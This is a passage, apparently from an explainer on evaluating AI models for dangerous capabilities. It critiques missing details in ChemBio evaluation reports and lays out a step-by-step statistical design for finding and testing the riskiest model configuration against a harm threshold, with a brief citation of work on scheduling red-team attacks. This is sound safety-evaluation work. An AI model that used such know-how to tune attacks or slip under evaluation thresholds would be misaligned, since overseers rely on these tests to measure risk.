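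Developers often omit even the information the standard calls for. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports fully described the methods used to get the model's best performance, and none specified what results would overturn its conclusions. Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78% of a wider collection of benchmark results had at least one undisclosed setup detail.

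These details can change a comparison. Reed and colleagues note that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when each question had a single correct choice. When the test's designers required all the correct choices, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

### A design for the running example

An evaluator with five configurations, 1,000 runs and a limit of 0.15 could proceed as follows:

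1. Write down the questions. Here they are which configuration is riskiest, what its rate is, and whether that rate is above 0.15.
2. Define each candidate completely, including the checkpoint, tools, system prompt, sampling settings and number of attempts per task. Decide in advance how to score runs that time out.
3. Draw about 540 items at random from the tasks that matter. Set aside 300 for confirmation and put the rest in a random order that all the configurations share.
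4. Use about 700 runs for Sequential Halving. Run all five configurations on the first 46 items, the best three on the next 77 and the best two on 116 more. Read the highest-scoring runs before each elimination to check for scoring errors.
5. Run the winner once on each of the 300 confirmation items. If the last two configurations finished within about 3 points of each other, report both as possibly the riskiest.
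6. Estimate the winner's rate from the confirmation runs alone. Report that it is above the limit if it completes at least 56 of the 300 tasks, which would happen about 5% of the time at a true rate of exactly 0.15. A smaller count does not clear the winner or the other four. That would take further runs, mostly of the configurations closest to the limit.
7. Simulate the whole plan several thousand times before the first real run, using several plausible sets of true rates.

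Results from earlier models can suggest rates for the simulation. However, *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) found that when conditions change, past success rates become less reliable for ordering a fixed library of tests, and feedback from earlier tests in the same evaluation helps.

With the rates in the running example and a correlation of 0.5, dividing the same 700 selection runs equally would raise the chance of a wrong pick from about 2% to about 6%. If the winner's true rate were only 0.20, the confirmation runs would have about a 75% chance of showing that it is above the limit. An evaluator who finds that chance too low can move runs from selection to confirmation.

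If all five rates were a hundred times smaller, 700 runs divided equally would produce about one completion in total. Before spending any of the budget, an evaluator who considers such rates plausible needs a more sensitive test, such as one that gives partial scores for steps towards the harmful outcome.
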